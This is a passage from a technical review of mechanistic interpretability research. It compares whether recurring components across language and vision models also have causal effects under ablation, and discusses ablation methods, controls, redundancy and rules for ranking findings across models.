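The table compares the seven cases. Recurrence and causal effect agree most clearly for GPT-2 neurons and for SAE features across seeds.

| Case | What researchers matched | What they removed | Controls | Did the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neurons (Nandan and colleagues) | Activations, across five seeds | All universal neurons at once | All non-universal neurons, according to the paper's results | Yes, for the group |
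| SAE features across seeds (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Directions, across 96 SAEs on one model | Random groups of stable or unstable features | Firing frequency, roughly | Yes, on average |
| Matched SAE features (Li) | Directions, one-to-one | A feature and, separately, its match | Random directions, SAEs trained on noise, shuffled matches | For 12% to 70% of pairs |
| Vision concepts (Thasarathan and colleagues; Mahner and colleagues) | Firing in a joint SAE; similarity dimensions of 162 models | Nothing that affected an output | None for firing frequency; shuffled images and untrained networks | Yes (0.63); no (0.01) |
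| Attention heads across seeds (Bali and colleagues) | Attention patterns | One head at a time | Other heads in the same layer | Partly reversed in deeper layers, on weak evidence |
| Head types in three models (Xu) | The position a head attends to | Small groups of heads | Random heads from the same layers, for most groups | Often not |
| Induction heads (Wang) | Attention on repeated random tokens | Five heads, or their whole community | Random heads inside and outside the same layers | Varied: five heads carried 4% to 61% of copying in the five models Wang counts |

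The cases differ in too many ways for the table to show which difference matters. In the two cases where the tests clearly agree, the researchers compared models or SAEs that differed only in seed. They removed components in bulk and measured the effect on ordinary text. The attention-head studies mostly removed fewer components, and two of the three used specific tasks. Even when the tests agree on groups of components, that is weak evidence that they agree on individual ones. Across all the features in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the rank correlation between recurrence and effect was at most 0.19 before correction.

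### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

An ablation has to replace the output it removes, and the choice of replacement can reverse the result. In a 2026 experiment on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, zero-ablating an attention head cut the activation of an SAE feature for repeated words by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. With another head, both methods cut a different feature's activation by about 30%.

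Suppose a head writes 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. Its output has a constant part, 5, and a part that varies with the input, plus or minus 1. Mean ablation removes only the varying part. Zero ablation also removes the constant, which later layers may depend on as they would a fixed bias. The head may never have output zero during training, so the later layers' output can also change in ways that have little to do with what the head normally contributes.

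Mean ablation can also miss a head that matters. If later layers respond roughly linearly, replacing a head's output with its average over a set of prompts leaves the average result on those prompts nearly unchanged, even if the head strongly affects the result on each one. The Gemma experiment averaged over its own test prompts, so the small overall change is weak evidence that the head is irrelevant to the feature. Measuring the change on each prompt separately would be a better test.

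Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the least damaging constant:

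a* = the constant that minimizes the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's

The value a* is the constant replacement that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent starting from the mean. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less. Zero and mean ablation each insert one constant, so neither does less damage than a*. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on a random other input, so its damage is an average over many constants, none of which does less damage than a*. Since a* already deletes everything the component carried about the input, any extra damage from another method must be spoofing.

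In the example above, if damage were the squared distance from the head's normal output, zero ablation would cause damage of 26, resample ablation 2 and mean ablation 1. The mean is the constant that causes the least damage here, but in a real network another constant usually causes less.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% as large as under zero ablation, 17.7% as large as under resample ablation and 33.0% as large as under mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect and almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect.

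The ablation method also changes which components rank highest. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a similar prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation can still understate a component's importance, because researchers fit the constant to the task. If a head pushes the output towards names on every IOI prompt, a constant can do the same, and the head will seem unimportant.

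These differences make the attention-head studies hard to compare, since Bali and colleagues used zero ablation while Xu and Wang used mean ablation. The differences matter less for SAE features, which are inactive on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for them.

### Coding errors and weak controls

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a coding error that makes an ablation remove the wrong thing. An attention layer computes a separate output for each head, then mixes these outputs by multiplying them by a matrix called the output projection. Researchers have to zero a head's output before this step. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection turns these into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Zeroing the first head before the projection gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and 2, which doesn't match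 removing either head.

Huang found this mistake in an existing program. On GPT-2 Small, the effects it computed for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and none of its top five heads were in the correct top five. In a study with this error, recurrence would probably seem unrelated to effect even if the two were related, because the measured effects would not be those of individual heads.

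Huang's results also show why accuracy can be a poor measure of an ablation's effect. On a task that involved copying a word, GPT-2 Small's top guess was right 99.5% of the time, although it typically gave the right word a probability of only 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered that probability to about 29% on average, a large drop that can leave the top guess unchanged. On an arithmetic task, accuracy started at 0%, so no ablation could lower it.

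Huang selected the five heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. This rules out a lucky selection but little else. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so the top five were almost certain to beat random heads. The comparison with random heads is more informative when researchers select heads by recurrence, because that selection doesn't use the effect.

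Testing the heads on a second task is a more demanding control. Removing the five heads one at a time also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by about 0.27 on average, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the effects on the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 in a larger run. These heads may therefore matter more for prediction in general than for copying in particular.

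### Single units and shared directions

Even a correct ablation can miss something important if it removes too small a unit. Suppose 100 neurons each write 0.1 along the same direction, and a later layer responds whenever the total is above 5. Removing one neuron lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, so the layer still responds. Removing the direction from the residual stream lowers the total to 0 and stops the response.

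Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found a similar contrast in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some units in the model's unusual MLP combine two inputs as "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates punctuation and common function words such as "the" from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating this unit changed the loss by less than 0.001, but removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. The ratio was 228 for a direction that marks sentence boundaries.

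These ratios probably overstate how special the directions are. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction usually carries very little of the variance, so removing it does little damage. A direction with the same variance as the one being tested would be a fairer control. Removing a direction also removes everything else the layer writes along it, so the effect isn't due to one unit's function alone.

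Oskin also removed the logical units from all the layers at once, which raised the loss by 5.16. The increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5, which suggests that the layers partly compensate for each other. But removing an equal number of random ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63, so most of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

This kind of redundancy can make a neuron pass either test while failing the other. If every model learns the same 100 neurons, each neuron recurs but has almost no effect on its own. If each model divides the direction among its neurons differently, the direction recurs but no individual neuron does, much like the unstable SAE features that lie in reproducible subspaces. A few neurons in one of these models might still carry most of the signal and have large effects, even though they don't recur.

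### Two networks with the same function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. They study linear networks with two layers of weights:

output = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, W₁x is the hidden layer, and W₂W₁x is the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

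For example, network A has two hidden units that copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, and it outputs their sum. In network B, Q adds the second hidden unit to the first, so the output weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Hidden unit 2 | x₂ | x₂ |
| Output | unit 1 + unit 2 | unit 1 |
| Output for the input (3, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Output after zeroing unit 2 | 3 | 5 |

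Hidden unit 2 has the same activation in both networks on every input, so it recurs perfectly. But removing it changes the output of network A and not that of network B. A researcher therefore can't tell from the unit's recurrence whether either network uses it.

The networks also represent similarity between inputs differently. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce perpendicular hidden vectors in network A, but vectors with a cosine of 0.71 in network B. Braun and colleagues prove that a network can fit the training data perfectly with almost arbitrary similarities between its hidden vectors. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to input noise doesn't remove this freedom.

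Networks are more robust to noise in their weights when their hidden activations and output weights are small, and the most robust networks all share one pattern of similarities. The same is true of networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the quantity that weight decay penalizes. Networks A and B each have a sum of 4. A network with one active unit, 0.84(x₁ + x₂), and an output weight of 1.19 computes the same function with the minimum sum, 2.83. It has no unit like network B's unused one.

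This somewhat supports the idea that features recur because they are useful, since pressure towards small weights removes parts that do nothing. But that pressure doesn't determine how the computation is divided among units. Two hidden units that both compute 0.59(x₁ + x₂), each with an output weight of 0.84, also reach the minimum of 2.83. Removing one of them halves the output, whereas removing the single active unit eliminates it.

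Real networks are not linear, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They made its hidden activations on 1,024 images together form a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class on the training set. They also describe two changes that leave the output identical. One adds a neuron with zero output weights, which could match a neuron in another network but has no effect on the output. The other duplicates a neuron and halves the output weights of both copies, so removing either copy has half the effect of removing the original neuron.

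These constructions prove that recurrence and causal effect can separate completely, but not how often training produces such networks.

### Does representational similarity guarantee functional similarity?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a result that seems to conflict with this one: if two representations are similar, they are also functionally similar. Their definitions use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), the amount that B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. For two hidden layers Z₁ and Z₂, an input X and a task answer Y that depends only on X:

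- The layers are representationally similar if I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0, so neither reveals anything about the input that the other doesn't.
- They are functionally similar for the task if I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0, so neither reveals anything about the answer that the other doesn't.

Two layers that contain the same information about the input also contain the same information about any answer that depends only on the input. The reverse is false, because two layers can contain the same information about the answer but different irrelevant details about the input.

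The two results don't conflict, because the researchers define function differently. Braun and colleagues mean the output the network produces, while Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable readout could extract from the hidden layer. If network A's output weights changed from (1, 1) to (1, −1), it would compute x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. Its function would change under the first definition but not the second, because the hidden layer would be the same and a suitable readout could still recover either answer. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues also define functional similarity by outputs, and note that similar representations can produce different outputs.

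The papers also differ on when two representations count as the same. Braun and colleagues would call the representations in networks A and B different, because the two networks represent different similarities between inputs. But each hidden layer can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same information. For Almudévar and Ortega, whether two representations are equivalent depends on which maps a researcher allows between the layers. A and B are equivalent if any linear map is allowed, but not if only rotations are.

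Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 vision models, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They trained a map from one model's layer to another's, then measured how accurately the second model's later layers performed with the mapped activations. As representational similarity approached 1, good performance became almost certain, but many pairs with low similarity also performed well.

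Neither theory justifies inferring a component's causal effect from its recurrence. The guarantee concerns information in whole layers, and a unit can carry information that the model doesn't use, as in network B.

### Checks when a component recurs but has a small effect

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Compare the match with chance and with untrained models. If untrained models share the component equally well, the architecture or the data may explain its recurrence, and there is no reason to expect an effect.
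2. Confirm that the code removes the right thing, before the output projection in the case of a head. An effect that appears after a correction means the earlier result was an error.
3. Record log-probability or KL divergence as well as accuracy, on inputs where the component is active. An effect that appears only here means the component changes the model's confidence or matters on rare inputs, as successor heads do on numbered lists.
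4. Replace the component's output with its output on inputs that lack the relevant information. If this has an effect and mean ablation didn't, the average had probably preserved the information.
5. Measure the component's direct effect on the output. A large direct effect with a small total effect points to self-repair.
6. Remove similar components together, then remove the direction they share. If the group's effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, and larger than that of a matched random group, the components probably back each other up.
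7. Repeat the ablation at earlier training checkpoints. A larger effect there would suggest that the component is left over from an earlier stage of training. If the effect is small throughout, the model probably doesn't use the component on the inputs tested.

### Checks when a component has a large effect but doesn't recur

Here the researcher should first make sure the effect is real, then look for a match that the original rule missed.

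1. Compare the effect with that of random components from the same layer, on inputs that played no part in the selection, and repeat the ablation on an unrelated task. Similar damage in either comparison suggests that removing the component harms the model in general.
2. Repeat the experiment with mean or optimal ablation. If the effect mostly disappears, the replacement value probably caused it. For an SAE feature, also remove only the part of its direction that lies outside any dominant direction in the activations. If this reproduces most of the effect, as in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, the way the SAE divides up large activations may be responsible.
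3. Relax the matching rule. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads often had their best match in a neighbouring layer. For SAE features, try a smaller dictionary, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger ones. A new match should still pass an output test. In one of Li's settings, 208 of 512 pairs failed this test even though both their encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7.
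4. Look for the component's direction or subspace in the other models, after fitting a rotation if they were trained separately. If it matches better than random subspaces do, the models probably share the structure but divide it among their components differently.
5. Add more training runs. A component that recurs in half of all runs will be missing from all four comparison models about 6% of the time, so a few failures to match don't show that it is unique.
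6. Test whether the other models show the same behaviour, and find the components they need for it. If they perform equally well with different components, the original component belongs to one of several possible mechanisms. If they lack the behaviour, the component may explain a real difference between the models.

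## Ranking findings by recurrence and effect together

A researcher who has measured both recurrence and effect for many components still has to decide which to study first. No published score seems to combine the two measures. Existing proposals deal with parts of the problem, such as what makes two components the same and how much evidence a claim needs.

### What counts as the same finding

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding from one language model to another. Trott proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond:

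| Axis | What a researcher would measure |
|---|---|
| Function | Whether components in each model do the same job, wherever they are |
| Position | The layer they are in, or how far through the network it is |
| Development | When they appear during training |
| Relations | Which other components they work with |
| Configuration | Which region of weight or activation space they occupy |

Trott thinks two components need to agree only on function to count as doing the same thing, though agreement on the other four axes adds confidence. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar depths, and they work with previous-token heads.

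Trott compared the timing and position of previous-token heads across nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. In nearly every run, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Position varied more. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott did not remove the heads, so the study did not test their function, which Trott considers the one essential axis.

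The recurrence count depends on what is counted as recurring. Huang repeated a search for important heads on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, and found heads in different positions, which Huang counts as a replication of the procedure but not of the heads. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the overall pattern of an earlier steering result about how models plan rhymes, but could not find the features that were supposed to explain it. Because a procedure, an effect and a component can each recur without the others, a count that combines them is not very informative.

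### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: a component's activity correlates with a behaviour.
- Intervention: changing the component changes the behaviour, on average, over the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, the output would have been different if the component had been different.

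Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Recurrence is only first-level evidence, even across a hundred models, because measuring it involves no intervention.

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what they measured, which alternative explanations they have not ruled out, and which models and inputs the claim covers. They also checked 186 claims from 50 papers, using a language model under human supervision, and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence. When seven language models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%, so the true share is uncertain.

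Joshi and colleagues also discuss transportability, the question of when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Causal inference has formal conditions for this, which depend on how the two settings differ. In the two small networks that illustrate Braun and colleagues' theory, the shared hidden unit's effect does not transfer because the output weights differ. Nobody can list the differences between two large language models so neatly, and Joshi and colleagues leave the practical use of these conditions to future research. For now, researchers have to measure a component's effect in the second model directly.

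Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a procedure with five stages:

1. Write down the hypothesis, and what would confirm it, before collecting data.
2. Extract candidate features, for example with an SAE.
3. Patch, ablate or steer to test whether the candidates affect the output.
4. Repeat the tests on reworded prompts, new content or a fine-tuned model.
5. Measure error rates and costs when the features serve as monitors in a deployed system.

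Munigety tried this on GPT-2 Small with the IOI task. The second stage found features that fired strongly when a particular name was the indirect object. Removing one lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on prompts with that name, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly after fifteen were removed together. Among the ten most selective features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that ranking by selectivity puts the wrong features first.

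In the fourth stage, the features still fired almost as strongly on reworded prompts, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. If a feature can keep its firing pattern and lose about half its effect within one model, matching activations across models are a poor guide to effect. Munigety's procedure does not test features on other models, though the fourth stage would be a natural place to do so.

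### A yes-or-no rule for replication

The nearest thing to a combined rule comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B learn arbitrary labels from a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They count a step in the mechanism as replicated in another model if it meets three conditions:

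- The same intervention changes the result in the same direction.
- The confidence interval excludes zero.
- A matched control shows no more than noise.

The sizes don't have to agree, and they differed by up to a factor of three.

The condition on direction is worth keeping in any ranking. If removing a component raises the loss by 0.3 in one model and lowers it by 0.3 in another, the effects average to zero and the component appears to do nothing. Averaging the absolute sizes instead would make it look consistently useful. Xu's interferer category serves the same purpose within a single model.

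The rule can also reveal a partial replication. Some heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, and their signal helps later heads look up the right label. Gao and Gao found that removing the detectors shifted this signal as predicted in all three models, but they established the expected effect on the answer only in Qwen.

However, a yes-or-no rule can't rank findings. With enough prompts, an effect of 0.02 can pass as easily as one of 0.40.

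### Five ways to rank three findings

In this invented example, a researcher looked for three components in five models and ablated each one wherever it was found. Each effect is the resulting increase in loss, measured in nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). An increase of 0.40 lowers the typical probability of the right token by a third, and one of 0.02 lowers it by 2%.

| Finding | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
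|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | not found | not found | not found |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Five simple rules produce four different orders, and each finding comes first under at least one rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep findings present in at least four models, then rank by average effect | 0.02 | dropped | 0.14 | C, A |
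| Keep findings with an average effect of at least 0.10 where present, then rank by recurrence | dropped | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | C, B |
| Multiply the share of models by the average effect where present | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | B, C, A |
| Take the smallest effect in any model, counting absence as zero | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Average over all models, counting absence as zero, and report the variation | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | B, C, A |

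Multiplying a component's recurrence by its mean effect in the models where it appears gives the same result as averaging its effect across all models, with absence counted as zero. If the component appears in k of n models and its effects add up to S, the product is (k/n) × (S/k) = S/n, which is that average. The product therefore adds no information unless the researcher measures recurrence in some other way, such as by the quality of the match.

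#### Filters

Which findings pass the two filters depends on the cutoffs. B would pass and rank first if the first filter required only two models, and C would drop out if the second required an effect of 0.15. Estimates near a cutoff are also unreliable. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sets of attention heads against a cutoff half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set should have passed. At least one set still passed 38% of the time when they estimated success rates from 100 prompts, and 16% of the time when they used 2,000. Researchers should therefore measure the findings that pass again on new prompts.

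Filtering by recurrence first saves work when ablation takes a lot of compute. In GPT-2 Small, it would reduce 36,864 neurons to about 2,100. Filtering by effect first usually means starting with one model, so what survives depends on which model the researcher chooses. With a cutoff of 0.10, a researcher would keep B and C in model 1, only B in model 2, only C in models 3 and 5, and nothing in model 4.

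*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some support for using both filters, though it tested recurrence across kinds of input rather than across models. It compared circuits found under five input conditions, and the parts shared by at least three conditions usually retained 95% or more of the full circuit's accuracy. Attention sinks were under-represented among the shared heads, so selecting for effect first may help remove these easily matched heads.

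#### The worst case

Ranking findings by their smallest effect across models puts A first, even though removing A has little effect in any of them. The rule also gets stricter as more models are tested, because another model can lower the minimum but never raise it. *XAI-Refine* (2026), a system for explaining models that predict a person's age from brain data, applies a similar rule to agreement across seeds. The rule makes more sense there because the question is whether a result is reproducible, not how large it is.

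A worst-case rule is useful for someone who needs one intervention to work in every model, but that person should also set a minimum useful effect. If the minimum were 0.10, none of the three findings would qualify, and choosing none would be better than choosing A.

#### Averages that include the variation

A random-effects average treats the five models as a sample from a larger population:

measured effect in model i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

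Here μ is the average effect in the population, uᵢ is how far model i departs from it, and eᵢ is measurement error. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) uses the same kind of structure for scientific replications, treating each study's effect as a draw from a shared population. If measurement error is negligible and the effects follow a normal distribution, the example gives these results:

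| Finding | Average | Standard deviation between models | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for a sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.11 to 0.43 | −0.51 to 0.83 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.53 |

B's lead of 0.02 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. A has no variation in this example, so its estimate stays at 0.02.

The normal distribution also describes B badly, because B's effect is either 0.40 or zero and no model is near the average of 0.16. Reporting "two of five models, 0.40 in each" would be more informative. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) similarly argues that an average replication rate is hard to interpret when replications of experiments differ in many ways that nobody can measure. Showing every model's result beside the average is an easy precaution,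 and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) does this for ablations in seven language models.

### When another component does the job

Counting B as zero in models 3, 4 and 5 assumes that nothing there does B's job. An experiment by He et al. gives a reason to doubt such assumptions. They replaced the outputs of sets of heads in GPT-2 models with outputs from a different IOI prompt, and looked for the smallest set that switched the answer more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different seeds, needed two each. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. A head that is essential in one model may have no counterpart in another that does the task equally well.

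Different components can also perform similar functions within one model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared the circuits for two ways of telling a model what is in a box. The circuits shared few heads in one group, but patching that group from one circuit to the other preserved performance better than patching any other group.

Suppose that in models 3, 4 and 5 a different component performs B's function, with an effect of 0.35 in each. The function's average effect is then 0.37 instead of 0.16, and its worst case is 0.35. If we ranked functions instead of particular components, B's function would come first or tie for first under all five rules.

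The function may also be spread over so many components that testing them one at a time finds nothing. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads in Qwen that suppress the label the model saw most recently. Removing them raised the right label's lead over the wrong one by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. In Llama, removing any one of 288 heads changed this lead by at most 0.12 nats. But on new prompts, removing the 24 highest-ranked candidates together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

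"Not found" can therefore mean several things, and each needs different treatment:

- If the model lacks the behaviour, zero is a fair value for the component's effect.
- If the model shows the behaviour, the researcher should look for the components responsible and measure their effect.
- If nobody has searched properly, the value is missing. Should B's unknown effects lie anywhere between 0 and 0.40, its average lies between 0.16 and 0.40.

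*XAI-Refine* keeps a similar distinction by labelling each seed's result as supporting, contradicting, inconclusive or unavailable.

Proving that a component has no substitute can take many interventions. He et al. tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Confirming that some small set of heads was enough for a task took 32 to about 45,000 interventions. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Most studies will have to leave some of these values unknown.

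### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Someone auditing a single model should rank findings by their effects in that model. B comes first in models 1 and 2, and C in models 3 and 5. A comes first in model 4, but with an effect of only 0.02, so the auditor should keep looking. Recurrence can suggest where to start, because components known from other models are candidates to test first. But the auditor should not discard findings for low recurrence, since that would remove B, the most important finding in models 1 and 2.

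An auditor who plans to change the model also needs to test competing explanations on unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that handles gender badly. The system might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might use gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible, but they lead to different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Testing those predictions shows which explanation should guide the repair.

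For predicting what the next model will contain, the average and its variation are the natural choice, and a researcher can test them by leaving out one model at a time. The average does badly on this test:

| Model left out | Highest average in the other four | Largest effect in the model left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C tied | B |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | B | C |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | B | C |

Apart from the tie, every prediction is wrong. The test is somewhat unfair when two findings are close, because leaving out a model where one is strong lowers that finding's average across the remaining models. Always choosing C, as the recurrence filter would, is right twice. Five models are too few to choose between B and C. Even a component found in all five might appear in only about half of all such models (the 95% interval for that share starts at 48%).

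The sample also has to resemble the model in question. Results from five seeds of one architecture are weak evidence about a different architecture. When Mahner and colleagues recalculated their recurrence scores for vision models using only models from other architectural families, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the originals. Recurrence in that collection therefore mostly did not depend on architectural family, but no comparable figure exists for causal effects.

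Filtering by recurrence first and then ranking by effect makes the most sense for a scientist who wants to know what trained networks generally learn and use. Ideally, the recurring unit would be a function, and each match would have passed an output test like Li's. C would rank first, but its five values matter more than their average of 0.14. The scientist should also check whether self-repair explains C's effect of zero in model 4. B would still deserve attention, because it might explain how models 1 and 2 differ from the other three.
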